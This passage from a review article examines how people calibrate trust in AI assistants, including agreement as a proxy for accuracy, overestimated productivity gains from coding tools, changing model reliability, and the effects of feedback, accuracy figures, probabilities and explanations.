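Ventura and colleagues also looked for improvement with experience. Each participant saw the AI's output for 15 images, including a cancer score and a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be. Trust fell over the series, but the fall was no longer significant once the analysis included which of five introductions to the AI each person had seen. They found no evidence that calibration improved, but their models of calibration over time did not give usable estimates, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to find out how accurate the AI was.

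Ventura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people noticed differences in the AI's performance, because the set of images a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was. Most of that could be an effect of the scoring. If Ruth and Tom both rate their trust at 0.7, and the AI was right on 90% of Ruth's images and 70% of Tom's, Ruth's trust is scored as 0.2 off and Tom's as perfectly calibrated. The trust ratings themselves are the better measure of what people noticed, and the set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in them.

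### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who don't see outcomes can still see whether the AI agrees with them, and they tend to judge it by that. On yes-or-no questions, if the person is right with probability u, the AI is right with probability a and their errors are unrelated, they agree this often:

agreement = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second those where both are wrong.

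| Person's own accuracy | Agreement if AI is right 50% of the time | If right 80% | If right 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| 95% | 50% | 77% | 95% |

How often an AI agrees with someone is a reasonable guide to its accuracy if that person is an expert, but almost useless if they are close to guessing. For a person who is right 60% of the time, agreement would rise by only 10 points as the AI's accuracy went from 50% to 100%. This could explain why trust hardly changed in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, where the task was hard and participants seem to have received no feedback on their answers. Participants rated their confidence in their own ability at about 80 out of 100, so they may have blamed the aid for many of the disagreements.

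Agreement can also make a tool seem more reliable than it is. If Ruth and her assistant both learned an outdated method from the same old tutorials, they will agree and both be wrong. More practice with the assistant would then strengthen her trust in its wrong answers.

Without feedback, people may notice some signs that an assistant is unreliable but fail to act on them. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback rated consistently wrong assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive than accurate ones, but relied on both about as much. People's estimates of how often an assistant was wrong tracked its actual error rate only when feedback confirmed the errors.

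### How people judge their own work with AI

People deciding when to use a tool also need to know how well they would do without it. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the AI, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it and how confident they were that they could finish the task alone. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, and self-confidence fell by 0.115. At those rates, the difference between the two ratings would shift by about 1.1 points in the AI's favour over five turns.

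Participants received no grades while writing, so only by comparing the AI's text with their own could they judge whether it was improving their essays or whether they were worse writers than they had thought. Park and colleagues did not have them write an essay alone, so nobody knows whether their loss of confidence was realistic. Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants. The 15.6% whose trust rose by at least two points had started lower, at 4.0 compared with 6.0, so some of that rise may be regression to the mean.

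In an experiment by the research organisation METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their forecasts were therefore 43 percentage points too optimistic, and their estimates after the study were still 39 points too optimistic.

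One likely reason is that the programmers did each task only once. Someone who finishes a repair in two hours with AI never finds out how long the repair would have taken without it. Tests can show whether the code works, but not whether the AI saved time.

In three experiments with 2,691 people in total, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar gap on short tasks such as arithmetic and editing. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. Their predictions for working alone were quite accurate, at 99 seconds compared with an actual 94, but they expected working with AI to take 43 seconds and it took 86. On the easier tasks, using AI was 10 seconds slower than working alone, partly because people had to write or paste in a request.

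Another experiment in the paper tested whether experience corrects this belief. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that they could do the easy tasks faster alone. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that using AI made people's judgment worse, at least in the short term. Two tasks are very little experience, though, and people might learn more if they timed themselves with and without AI.

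*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, finds that results based on people's perceptions are generally more positive than objective measurements. But *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which professional programmers at one company underestimated how much Copilot had helped them.

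More recent figures are harder to check. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier experiment, but they may also have overcorrected or done work that AI helps with less.

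### Updates and uneven skills

A person can judge a tool correctly and be wrong a few months later because the tool has changed. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, and ten of the original programmers took part. AI cut their task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. A programmer who had correctly learned from the first experiment that AI slowed them down would probably have been wrong to still believe that by the second.

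The size of the change is uncertain. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR thinks the true improvement was probably larger than its estimate.

Frequent updates make an assistant's reliability hard to estimate, even for someone who checks every answer. If Ruth's assistant is right 80% of the time and she checks 25 answers, its success rate in her sample will usually fall between about 64% and 96%. She would need around 100 checks to narrow that range to 72–88%, and the company may have replaced the model by then. This may be one reason people seem insensitive to small differences in reliability.

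The assistant's skill also varies from task to task. Suppose it is right on 95% of Ruth's ordinary problems and 40% of those that involve time zones. If nine in ten of her problems are ordinary, its overall success rate is 89.5%. If Ruth estimated 90%, she would be almost exactly right overall but 50 points too high for time zones. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure drivers' experience by the range of situations they have met rather than by time or distance, since a driver can spend many hours or miles in the same easy situation.

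People adjust their trust to the task, though not necessarily to the tool's reliability. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least when it drafted and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task for which they most wanted it to ask permission first. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not cause the same drop in trust. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students trusted the agent less with the email because other people could see the action and the students could not undo it.

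The paper calls this calibrating trust by task. But it measured success only through the students' own ratings, so it shows that trust differed between tasks but not whether those differences matched the tool's reliability. It also cites research by Biswas and colleagues in which people based their expectations of a multi-purpose AI on earlier tasks and revised those expectations cautiously when they moved to new tasks. If Ruth's assistant handles her first ten ordinary problems well, she may expect too much of it when she reaches the time-zone problems.

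### What improves calibration

Outcome feedback has the clearest effect. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received it relied much more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback can also lead people to overreact to one bad result, so showing the tool's overall record as well may help.

A tool's maker can tell people how accurate it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested this with AI advisers that helped people detect lies. People relied less on the two weaker advisers when shown the advisers' true accuracy, which was lower than they had expected and only 20% for the weakest. Knowing the best adviser's accuracy made no difference, because it was about what people had expected. A single accuracy figure can correct people's general level of trust, but they can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

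Warnings about specific weaknesses have had smaller effects. Ventura and colleagues told one group that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Compared with the group given the least information, this group differed significantly in how well its trust in individual predictions was calibrated on three of six benchmarks, and in how well its accuracy estimates were calibrated on four. On average, which of the five introductions people received explained only about 3% of the variation. Showing people examples where the AI was confident or unconfident made no clear difference.

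To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a tool can show how likely each answer is to be correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared this with written explanations on a set of reasoning problems:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from incorrect AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
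| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |

The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were right, a risk that Lucas and colleagues also describe. If these differences are real, people would get more answers right with the probabilities when the AI is right less than about 72% of the time, and with the explanations when it is right more often than that. But the differences across the four types of support were not statistically significant, although the difference in recovery came close (p = .055). The AI's answer itself made much more difference than anything shown with it. Accuracy was 24.6% among people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% among people with AI, and there was no evidence that the probabilities or explanations raised it further.

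Srinivasan and Thomason got better results when they matched the kind of help to the user's trust. But they measured the benefit at each decision, and did not test whether people would still judge the AI more accurately once the extra help stopped.
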